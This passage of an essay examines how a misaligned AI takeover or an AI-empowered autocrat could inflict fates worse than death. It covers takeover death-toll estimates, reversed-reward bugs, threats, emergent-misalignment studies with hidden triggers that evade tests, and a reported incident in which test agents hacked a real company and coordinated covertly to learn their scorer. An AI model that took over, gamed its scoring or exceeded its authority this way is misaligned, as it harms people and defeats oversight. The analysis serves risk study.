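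The AI might keep humans alive because it cares slightly about them for their own sake, or as part of a trade, if aliens or other AIs would reward it. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate each do what the other wants because they can predict each other's behaviour. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI has at least a weak motive of either kind. He allows a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was racing other AIs or neglected to act on it. That leaves about a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people.

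After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives, he considers three causes of death.

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

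Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to about half of living people.

Greenblatt describes his Redwood Research notes as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He originally gave a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people. In a later comment on a forum copy, he was a little less optimistic, giving perhaps a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of people or do something similarly bad to them.

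One reader objected that an agent can care slightly about something and still devote nothing to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their money on apples. An AI that slightly valued humans might similarly prefer the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting for them. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He added that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about an AI that acquired its goals in a very different way.

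Greenblatt's figures imply that if humanity avoids extinction, about 65% of living people survive, or 5.2 billion of eight billion. The figures don't cover how those people would live. He notes that an AI with a weak motive to preserve humans might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the environment outside. Many people might adapt to that if they had company and decent care, as many locked-in patients do. Some people in his death toll might also be alive and suffering, because he counts some forced changes to the mind as death.

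### A distorted wish to keep humans

Soares doubts that an AI's weak concern for humans would do them much good. In an online reply to Greenblatt, he said that such concern would probably become distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. If they were, he thought the result would probably be bad for them. The best outcome he expects from a rogue superintelligence is that it leaves humans as something like zoo animals.

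If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* compares how an AI might treat humans to how humans treat nature. People work harder to save pandas than giant earwigs, and many would change the parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise prefer an edited version, such as humans without music or without loneliness.

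A distorted wish does not have to cause suffering, since people who never felt lonely might be happier than we are. Such a wish would lead to fates worse than death for living people only if the AI wanted real, conscious humans, used existing ones instead of designing new ones, and kept them in terrible conditions.

The AI might be satisfied with something that takes far fewer resources than a conscious human. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes a parable by Soares in which an AI burns everyone for fuel and then fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets. Their dances, which have no audience, satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. A reader of Greenblatt's notes made the same point by saying that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet. Another reader thought that an AI with goals about humans would almost always create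 crude simulations of humans that praised its work all day.

Trade could also distort how an AI treats people. Some buyers might want humans to flourish, but one commenter suggested that others might just be curious about them, or want them in a pleasant zoo built partly for another purpose. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for humans as killing them. A buyer who saw humans as specimens might not care whether they were happy, but might be content with a frozen copy, which would feel nothing.

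If a distorted wish did lead the AI to keep people alive, it might keep all of them alive, potentially billions. But it would have no particular reason to cause pain. The most likely results seem to be confinement and altered minds. Whether these are worse than death depends heavily on the details and on one's theory of wellbeing.

### Near misses

In a near miss, developers get most of an AI's goals right but make a mistake that causes great harm. For example, an AI with the goal of keeping everyone alive as long as possible might not have learned that people may reasonably refuse treatment. It could then keep billions of very ill people alive for centuries against their will. An AI could also learn from humans that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and then punish people far longer than anyone intended.

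An AI with even a rough understanding of human values would probably know that people hate to suffer. But it might not recognise every kind of suffering, and people disagree about when suffering is acceptable. An AI could know that punishment hurts and still think that people wanted it to punish.

Near misses may be rare among takeovers. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that making an AI care about humans robustly would require alignment to go very well, in which case the AI probably would not take over. This seems right for an AI that cares about people's freedom, but less convincing for one that cares about their health or safety, because it might take over to protect them.

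If alignment research turned an AI that ignored people into one that cared about them in slightly the wrong way, it would make extinction less likely but could make fates worse than death more likely. The research could still be good overall, since success would prevent both.

### Reversed goals

The worst possible error would be to reverse a good goal. An AI that could accurately measure how well people's lives were going, and tried to make them as bad as possible, would create fates worse than death and prolong them.

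Researchers have already reversed an AI's goal by accident on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a style that people preferred. Human workers chose the best of four samples, and the model learned to write text that people would rate highly. A penalty during training also kept the text close to natural language.

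While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The workers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

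The accident showed that a simple bug can turn information about what people want into a guide to what they dislike, and that a model can pursue the reversed goal competently. But GPT-2 could only write text and could not stop anyone from fixing the bug. Its reward measured whether people liked a passage, which is far easier to learn than what makes a human life go well or badly.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has informally estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a reversed goal at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. He gave the figure in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the OpenAI accident ("hyperexistential" means worse than extinction). He had no definite estimate beforehand, but thought he would have said about 1 in 3,000. Another participant's arguments persuaded him to lower it tenfold.

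That participant put the chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. Such an AI would probably fail to learn anything. If it did learn, the error would be obvious long before the AI was clever enough to hide it. The participant thought this kind of bug was more plausible if developers gave a goal to an AI that was already very capable, but seriously doubted that they would build AI that way.

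Modern AI falls between these two cases. Companies first train a model on huge amounts of text and then train it to behave in particular ways, so it has already learned a lot when the second stage begins. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in the same order, which helps explain why the model could write fluently while pursuing the wrong goal. A model that suddenly gave only terrible answers would still be easy to notice, unless it already had the ability and a reason to hide the change.

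Other participants pointed out that the bug would lead to this outcome only in a system that was nearly perfect in every other way. If the AI's idea of human welfare were inaccurate, reversing it might produce nonsense, or an AI that used people as fuel.

Kokotajlo's figure already accounts for the chance that no takeover happens. If, for illustration, the chance of a misaligned AI takeover were 10%, a total risk of 1 in 30,000 would mean that 1 in 3,000 such takeovers involved a reversed goal. That share is still small, and the risk matters mainly because so many people could suffer so severely, for as long as the AI could keep them alive.

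### People as sources of information

An AI might also hurt people to learn from them. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might run conscious simulations of human minds to understand human psychology, then discard them once they were no longer informative.

An AI's experiments would affect living people only if it experimented on them directly, or if it simulated those particular people and the copies counted as the same people. The AI would also have to lack an easier way to get the information it needed. A very capable AI might learn most of what it wanted from existing records, and for many purposes a simulation of an invented person would be as useful as a copy of a real one.

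It is also hard to see why an AI would need billions of subjects. If it experimented on a million people, about 0.01% of living people would be affected, and the experiments would probably end when it had its answers. Gloor has pointed out that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, could spend much more of its resources on gathering useful information. But even an AI like this would have no reason to make its subjects suffer more than its research required.

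### Threats

Threats are more worrying because the AI would make people suffer on purpose. An AI that had captured humans could threaten to hurt them unless another powerful agent that cared about them met its demands. Greenblatt thinks such threats are unlikely but would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

To use people's suffering as a threat, the AI would need someone to threaten. After a complete takeover it would have effectively all the power on Earth, so the target would have to be somewhere else, such as an alien civilisation. Before then, it might threaten a rival AI that cared about people. The risk from such threats could therefore be greater during the struggle for control than afterwards, although any suffering might also be shorter.

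The target would also have to be willing to give in. A participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* remarked that it is bad to be an agent that others can benefit from threatening. Others gain little by threatening an agent they can predict will refuse. Agents that care about humans could also hide that they do. But the AI making the threat might misjudge its target, or carry out one threat to make the next more believable.

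Greenblatt's hope that someone will trade with the AI to keep humans alive requires powerful agents who care about us. An AI could also threaten those agents with harm to humans. Someone who expects trade to save many people should therefore take threats more seriously than someone who expects no outside agents to care. But trade is more likely than threats, because both sides can gain from an honest trade, whereas only the threatener gains from a successful threat and neither side gains if the threat is carried out.

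### Cruelty learned from humans

Spite is a desire for others to suffer for its own sake. Human writing contains a lot of revenge and sadism, and an AI that learned to imitate humans might learn these too. It is less clear why training would turn an ability to imitate spite into a lasting desire. For example, if a developer accidentally rewarded an AI for threatening a rival, the AI might learn that threats work without coming to value suffering.

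Some experiments have made AI models express hostility towards humans. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write computer code with security flaws.

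According to Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers to requests for philosophical reflections included the claim that humanity should be enslaved to AI, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba Cloud. How the behaviour spreads from one task to another remains unclear, according to Nature Asia.

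Later researchers have produced the effect with other training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports, using eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Answers counted |
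|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% | 1,344 |
| Finance | 34.5% | 1,344 |
| Sports | 27.3% | 1,344 |
| Aesthetic preferences (harmless) | 5.88% | 918 |
| Scatological preferences (harmless) | 4.52% | 1,039 |

The first three figures are not directly comparable with the last two because the studies used different questions and scoring methods. In *Position*, another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment, and the percentages leave out incoherent answers.

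The rates after training on harmless data are similar to the 4.01% that other researchers found after fine-tuning a model on insecure code. A model can apparently start giving bad answers without anyone teaching it to do harm, so some emergent misalignment may be a side effect of unusual training rather than malice learned from malicious examples. That explanation fits less well with the much higher rates after training on medicine, finance and sports.

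### What lies behind the hostile answers

One popular explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from the text they read, and that fine-tuning can bring out a nastier one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models by looking for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that roughly correspond to particular ideas or traits. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

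Directly changing individual features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it could also return misaligned models almost to normal. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written documents. These did not reliably produce the same effect, but artificial pairs of instructions and responses based on the same content did. Training an AI on text about cruelty may therefore be much less dangerous than training it to give cruel responses. The model could still have first learned what a cruel character is like from human text, and a developer's later mistake could then bring that character out.

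The model may not adopt a new character at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. A model damaged this way might say hostile things because it was confused. It would be dangerous to rely on, but its hostile statements would be a poor guide to what it would do with power and time to plan.

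The models also describe themselves inconsistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an Alibaba model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned AI systems. Those that claimed to be aligned might have been deceptive, but they might equally have had no consistent picture of what they were.

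Developers can also miss emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models were misaligned only when the prompt contained certain words or resembled the training data. Mixing harmless data into the training set, or fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, hid the problem from general tests without removing it. A model that usually seemed friendly could therefore still have a cruel tendency when someone gave it real power.

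This research shows that models that learn from human text can become cruel after fairly small changes in training, but not that a model would keep people in misery for years. A model's answer to a question can reveal a hostile attitude without showing that the model has a goal it would pursue across many tasks, protect from change and still hold after a takeover. Greenblatt also expects that an AI thinking carefully about its goals would probably not want something as specific as harm to the people alive now. An AI that wants to enslave humanity does not necessarily want humans to suffer, although an enslaved population might suffer a great deal.

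### Malice or doing the task

How AI agents act when they exceed their authority may reveal more about their motives than their answers to questions do. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

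METR thought the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This looks much more like excessive interest in the task than malice. The agents attacked a real company, but apparently because doing so helped them get something else they wanted.

One incident cannot rule out malice in other systems. The test was about hacking, so it gave the agents little opportunity to be cruel. An AI's motives are also hard to establish, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. Still, the agents had a chance to do something nobody had authorised, and METR found them pursuing information about a score.

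The fine-tuned models are better evidence of malice, but researchers deliberately trained most of them on harmful examples. The Hugging Face agents were closer to the kind of AI that might take over, because they acted together over many steps in the real world. Task-seeking therefore seems a more likely motive for a misaligned AI than malice, though the evidence is thin.

If that guess is right, most deaths in a takeover would probably come from indifference or from the AI's efforts to win, and deliberate torment would be rare. People would face more danger of lasting misery if the AI's task involved them. An AI that pursued high ratings from humans, for example, might keep people alive to give those ratings, and would have little reason to prevent their suffering as long as the ratings were good.

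## How a human autocrat could inflict such fates

An autocrat with obedient AI would not need anyone's work or loyalty. Whether he would still make people suffer depends on why rulers do so and on what sort of person wins that much power.

### Why rulers hurt people

Dictators have used cruelty to frighten opponents, to get confessions and labour, and to punish people they hated. Some have acted for an ideology, and some seem to have enjoyed it. These motives usually occur together, but some would be much more likely to persist than others if the ruler had no rivals left and machines did all the work.

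| Motive | Would it survive once the ruler is secure and AI does all the work? | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring opposition | Mostly not, unless he still feels threatened | Dissidents and their families |
| Extracting confessions | Mostly not | Suspects |
| Extracting labour | No | Prisoners and the poor |
| Punishing enemies | Yes | Rivals and critics |
| Serving an ideology | Yes, if it holds that some people deserve to suffer | Whole groups, perhaps very large ones |
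| Enjoying dominance | Yes | People around the ruler |
| Sadism | Yes | Anyone he chooses |

Making an example of someone is pointless when nobody can rebel, but a ruler may still do it if he doesn't believe he is safe. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals before the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, when the Soviet authorities recorded more than 680,000 death sentences.

Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented treason, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues. A future ruler who wanted the truth would learn more from total surveillance than from torture, and one who wanted a false confession to show the public could have AI fabricate it. He would need the prisoner only if he wanted to dominate her and hear her give in.

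Forced labour would make no economic sense once machines worked better than prisoners and cost less. An autocrat who no longer needed the prisoners' work might free them, but he would also have one less reason to feed them, and might kill them or forget about them.

The other motives don't depend on the ruler needing anything. Hatred of a particular person can outlast any threat she poses. Someone who enjoys dominating others may be satisfied with flattery and obedience, but a sadist is satisfied only when they suffer.

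Much of the cruelty in real dictatorships comes from guards and policemen acting on their own, or from officials who steal the prisoners' food. AI guards that did exactly what the ruler wanted would end that. But they would also never overlook a broken rule or smuggle in a letter. The prisoners' treatment would therefore depend much more than it ever has on the wishes of one person or a few people.

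### Do cruel people rise to power?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with malevolent personalities often gain power and do enormous harm with it. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration
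- psychopathy, which combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness
- sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain

Most people have these traits to a slight degree. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" if they have at least some of them to a very high degree, such as someone who would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to secure his position. The traits also tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a review that combined the results of earlier studies, found substantial correlations among the first three.

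There are several reasons to expect such people at the top. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and fame, so they try harder to get them. In a country without the rule of law, anyone reluctant to murder or betray colleagues is at a serious disadvantage. A clever, patient person can also hide his character, as many dictators did by posing as selfless visionaries.

Althaus and Baumann rely heavily on the examples of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao reportedly took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, said Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann also list Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Nicolae Ceaușescu, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il as dictators with clearly malevolent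 traits.

These cases show that malevolent people can win absolute power, but not how often they do. Althaus and Baumann say only that such people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. A later post that Althaus co-wrote, *What is malevolence?*, defines malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue other people's wellbeing or fail to value it. It says that people in power are probably substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently.

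Psychologists have trouble testing this because the people who matter most rarely take part in their studies. Many studies of psychopaths use prisoners, who tend to be the impulsive ones that got caught. *Reimagining malevolence* points out that current tests identify the people who do the most obvious harm, who may not be those who do the most harm overall. A ruler who had planned his rise for 30 years would probably score low on impulsiveness.

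It also matters whether the climb to power favours people who enjoy cruelty or just those willing to use it. One participant in the online discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* compared it to baseball. Players have to run, but a love of running doesn't make someone a great player, because it takes time away from learning to hit. Similarly, a sadist might waste effort hurting people who don't matter to his rise, get a bad reputation and struggle to keep allies. This seems right about sadism, but callousness has fewer of these drawbacks, and a callous ruler might leave people in misery simply because he didn't care.

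Another participant in that discussion gave the only numbers. They guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when not under pressure, and that the figure for absolute rulers would be about 10%. The second guess implies very strong selection, since such a person would have to be 11 times as likely as anyone else to gain absolute power (the odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9). Neither figure comes from data, and a reader who thinks people gain power mostly through competence would put the figure for rulers much closer to 1%.

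### Diagnosing dictators at a distance

The American Psychiatric Association has told its members since 1973 not to give professional opinions about public figures they haven't examined. It adopted the rule after a magazine published psychiatrists' opinions of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who sued the magazine and won. Psychiatrists can't examine Stalin or Mao, so the evidence about them comes from rumours, memoirs and biographies, whose authors already knew how many people these men had killed.

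Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists may see signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. If so, the apparent link between personality and atrocity could partly be an illusion. People who met the dictators were no better at judging them. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements.

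Power may make people worse, so a dictator's cruelty in old age is weak evidence that he was cruel before he gained power. Civil war and lawlessness can produce both cruel leaders and mass killing, so the two may occur together even if the leader's character doesn't contribute to the killing.

There is better evidence that leaders matter, whatever the right diagnosis. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths is more or less random, so changes afterwards are a fair test of the leader's effect. The paper found that economic growth changed after these deaths, mainly in autocracies.

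The Soviet camps are a more direct example. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and before the end of the month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million of roughly 2.5 million prisoners. The country still had the same party, police and official ideology. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's police chief, proposed the amnesty, though he was not known for kindness. He reported that only about 221,000 of the prisoners were especially dangerous to the state.

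So one man's death could free more than a million people, even though his successors had helped him imprison them. The diagnosis a psychiatrist would give an autocrat matters much less to the people living under him than whether he wants anyone to suffer when he gains nothing from it.

### Believing that people deserve it

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. For some fanatics, wrongdoers include everyone who doesn't share their beliefs.

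*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good people and irredeemably evil ones, and will use any means to win. It treats fanaticism as a matter of degree and distinguishes it from malevolence, since many fanatics will die for their cause, which a selfish person wouldn't do. But the leaders of fanatical movements almost always had strong malevolent traits too, while many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

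The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though it acknowledges that its classifications are debatable and that no single cause explains any atrocity. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay objected that worldviews that their supporters consider liberal and rational can be deadly too, citing the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. Western powers encouraged those killings and supported them with intelligence. The objection is a good reason not to assume that a ruler is safe because he sounds moderate. But the killings served a political struggle, and a ruler who had already won would have less reason to repeat them.

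A fanatical autocrat may still have reasons to make people suffer after he has won. The essay observes that the Nazi camps, the Soviet Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons used cruelty to deter people, control them and get information, but that the suffering often went beyond what these purposes required. It suggests that the people in charge also thought their victims deserved it. The view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is called retributivism, and a mild form of it is very common. Most people think that a murderer should suffer to some extent, even if that benefits no one else.

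To find out how many people hold an extreme version of this view, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever. They counted only people who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

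| Countries | Share who met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and Pakistan | 11% to 14% |
| China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | 19% to 25% |

Without the other two conditions, more than half of the participants said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter of them said at least 7% (about 560 million).

These answers probably greatly overstate what people would do. The paper warns that the questions were abstract, that the samples weren't representative, and that people often rush through paid surveys. Many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and almost two-thirds of the original sample didn't meet the criteria. Moving a slider to 7% takes no effort, and most people who did it would surely be horrified to see it happen. But the survey makes it hard to believe that only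 a few monsters wish for endless punishment. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

Cruelty that comes from belief could affect far more people than cruelty that comes from personal hatred. A vindictive ruler has to know who his enemies are, and even Stalin could only have known a few thousand people. A ruler who believes that unbelievers or class enemies deserve to suffer can give one order that covers hundreds of millions.

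### Torture under different kinds of government

Two projects grade governments on cruelty every year. One of them, the Political Terror Scale, uses annual reports by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department to place each country on one of five levels. At level 1, torture is rare and people don't go to prison for their views. At level 5, terror affects the whole population, and leaders accept no limits on how they pursue their goals.

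V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to grade its freedom from torture on a scale of 0 to 4. A country gets 0 if its leaders approve of systematic torture, and 1 if torture is frequent but top leaders often don't order it and do little to stop it. This difference would matter a lot after a takeover, because an autocrat with AI police could easily end torture he hadn't ordered.

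On measures like these, established democracies do much better than dictatorships, but a few elections don't seem to be enough. Davenport and Armstrong's *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004) used data from 1976 to 1996 and found that becoming more democratic made no clear difference to repression until a country was already quite democratic.

Democracies also torture people. In 2014 the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA had held at least 119 people after the September 2001 attacks and had used what the agency called enhanced interrogation on at least 39 of them. Police in many democracies abuse ordinary criminal suspects, usually attracting less attention. The political scientist Darius Rejali argued in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that democracies led the way in using methods that leave few marks, because people there were watching for abuse.

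*What Stops the Torture?* (Conrad and Moore, 2010) found that a state whose agents tortured people in one year had a 93% chance of doing so in the next. States rarely stopped while they faced violent opposition. Once the violence ended, states with a free press and broad voting rights were considerably more likely to stop. An autocrat might face no violent opposition, which would make him more likely to stop, but his state would also lack a free press and broad voting rights.

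The harshest dictatorships don't necessarily torture the most people. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, argued that dictatorships which allow several parties torture more than those which allow one or none. When a government allows a little opposition, people sometimes go further than it will tolerate, but hardly anyone dares to oppose a government that allows none. A world autocrat might therefore torture very few people because everyone else was too frightened to oppose him.

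Death tolls are a rougher record, but they go further back. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost all of private life. Other authoritarian regimes account for 30% and democracies for less than 3%. The essay also notes that deaths can be a poor measure of suffering. North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but the essay describes the lives of most of its 26 million people as full of misery, which does not necessarily make them worse than death.

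### The share of people in the worst camps

Camps are the best-documented places where large numbers of people might have been better off dead. Dividing the number of prisoners by the country's population gives a rough idea of what share of its people a very cruel government holds at once.

| System | People held | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet camps and labour colonies, January 1950 | 2.56 million | About 179 million | 1.4% |
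| The same plus special settlements, January 1953 | 5.2 million | About 188 million | 2.8% |
| North Korean political prison camps, 2014 | 80,000 to 120,000 | About 25 million | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The Soviet numbers come from state archives, which Viktor Zemskov and other historians studied once they became accessible. The numbers for camps and colonies peaked in 1950. The state also deported families and whole ethnic groups to special settlements, remote places they could not leave. A United Nations commission of inquiry estimated the North Korean range from escapees' accounts, satellite images and other outside evidence because the government refused to let it in.

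If a world ruler imprisoned people at North Korea's rate, between 26 and 38 million of the world's eight billion people would be imprisoned. At the rate of the Soviet camps, the number would be about 115 million. These figures only illustrate scale, since there is no particular reason to expect a world ruler to resemble Stalin or the Kims.

The shares could be too low, since they count prisoners on a single day. Anne Applebaum estimates in *Gulag* (2003) that about 18 million people passed through the Soviet camps and colonies, seven times as many as were there at the peak. Single-day counts also leave out people who had already died in the camps, and these leave out people in ordinary prisons and police cells. National averages hide what happens to particular groups. In one county in Xinjiang, for example, the state detained about an eighth of minority adults. Some regimes hardly needed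 camps to impose forced labour. The Khmer Rouge imposed it on nearly everyone in Cambodia, and between a fifth and a quarter of the population died in less than four years.

But not everyone in a camp has a fate worse than death. Most Soviet prisoners in 1950 had not been convicted of political crimes, conditions varied greatly between camps, and many prisoners served their sentences and went home. Those who then lived contentedly for decades probably did not have a fate worse than death. North Korea's political prisoners usually have no prospect of release, so a higher proportion of them may have such a fate, even though they are a smaller percentage of the population.

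### What rulers do with better information

A ruler who doesn't know who opposes him may punish whole villages or try to buy everyone's support. With better surveillance, he could leave harmless people alone, but he could also find many more people to punish.

Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, comparing changes in counties with new systems to changes in the others over the same period. Counties with the new systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also provided fewer public goods, a category that includes schools and healthcare.

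Xu's explanation is that dictators use both force and generosity to prevent revolts. When they can't tell who is dangerous, they have to be generous to everyone, which is expensive. Once they can identify the few determined opponents, they can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. On this account, better information made even ordinary citizens who were never in danger of arrest worse off.

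Evidence from the Syrian civil war suggests that surveillance also affects whom a government kills. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) sorted records of killings by whether the government seemed to have targeted the victims individually. A larger share of the killings was targeted where people had better internet access, which also let the government spy on them. Places in a war zone differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Xu's comparison.

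Surveillance can also stop protests before they become large enough for soldiers to attack them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that this helped suppress later protests. But *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reported that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killings of opponents. The dictators could have increased both because they felt threatened, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

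Together, these studies suggest that better information makes violence more selective, but they give little reason to think it makes violence disappear. This would benefit most people under an autocrat if he had no quarrel with them, but it would be terrible for a committed dissident, who could no longer hide among them.

All these governments still had something to fear. An autocrat who had found every opponent and made revolt impossible would no longer need violence to stay in power. He might stop using it, but he would also have a list of everyone who had ever spoken against him, and he could still punish them for it.

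### The case for a kind autocrat

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, makes the optimistic case in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had plenty of time to reflect. Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things but would probably create a good world if he had everything he wanted and no need to defend his position.

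On this view, dictators are cruel mostly because they have to be. A ruler whose power depends on a few generals and cronies has to buy them off, crush rivals and repress everyone else, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin loves faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin probably does love being admired, but people don't have to suffer to admire him, and their suffering may even spoil his enjoyment a little.

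The rest of what a dictator wants is mostly ordinary. He has friends, people he loves, and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. If he is patriotic, he wants his country to prosper. Habryka also thinks that people consistently exaggerate how evil their enemies are, and that leaders reach the top mainly because they are competent. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would mean that hundreds of millions of people are worse.

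Abundance makes this case much stronger. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If AI made it a thousand times larger and one man owned all of it, he could give each of eight billion people $100,000 a year with about 0.7% of his income. Even someone who cared very little about strangers might pay that much to be the most beloved ruler in history.

Some hereditary monarchs had secure positions and comfortable lives, so they offer a rough test of the idea that secure rulers are usually monsters. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one participant looked at some examples and thought about half had been pretty good rulers, while the others had let the nobles around them exploit everyone else. Another pointed out that subjects and courtiers have always had reasons to blame a king's advisers instead of the king. The survey was informal and covered only a few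 cases, but it counts against the idea. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats whose policies they consider relatively beneficial, including Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Cruelty would be cheap too

Habryka concedes that an autocrat who really hated someone could have that person tortured for eternity, and could do the same to thousands of enemies. He thinks this would be bad, but expects the good the ruler would do across the universe to matter more, because only a much stranger mind would create trillions of new people just to torture them.

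Much of that good would go to people who don't exist yet, who don't count on the narrow person-affecting view, while the victims would be alive at the takeover. Five thousand victims would still be fewer than one in a million living people, so nearly everyone else could have a wonderful life. The proportion would be far higher if the ruler hated a nation or a religion.

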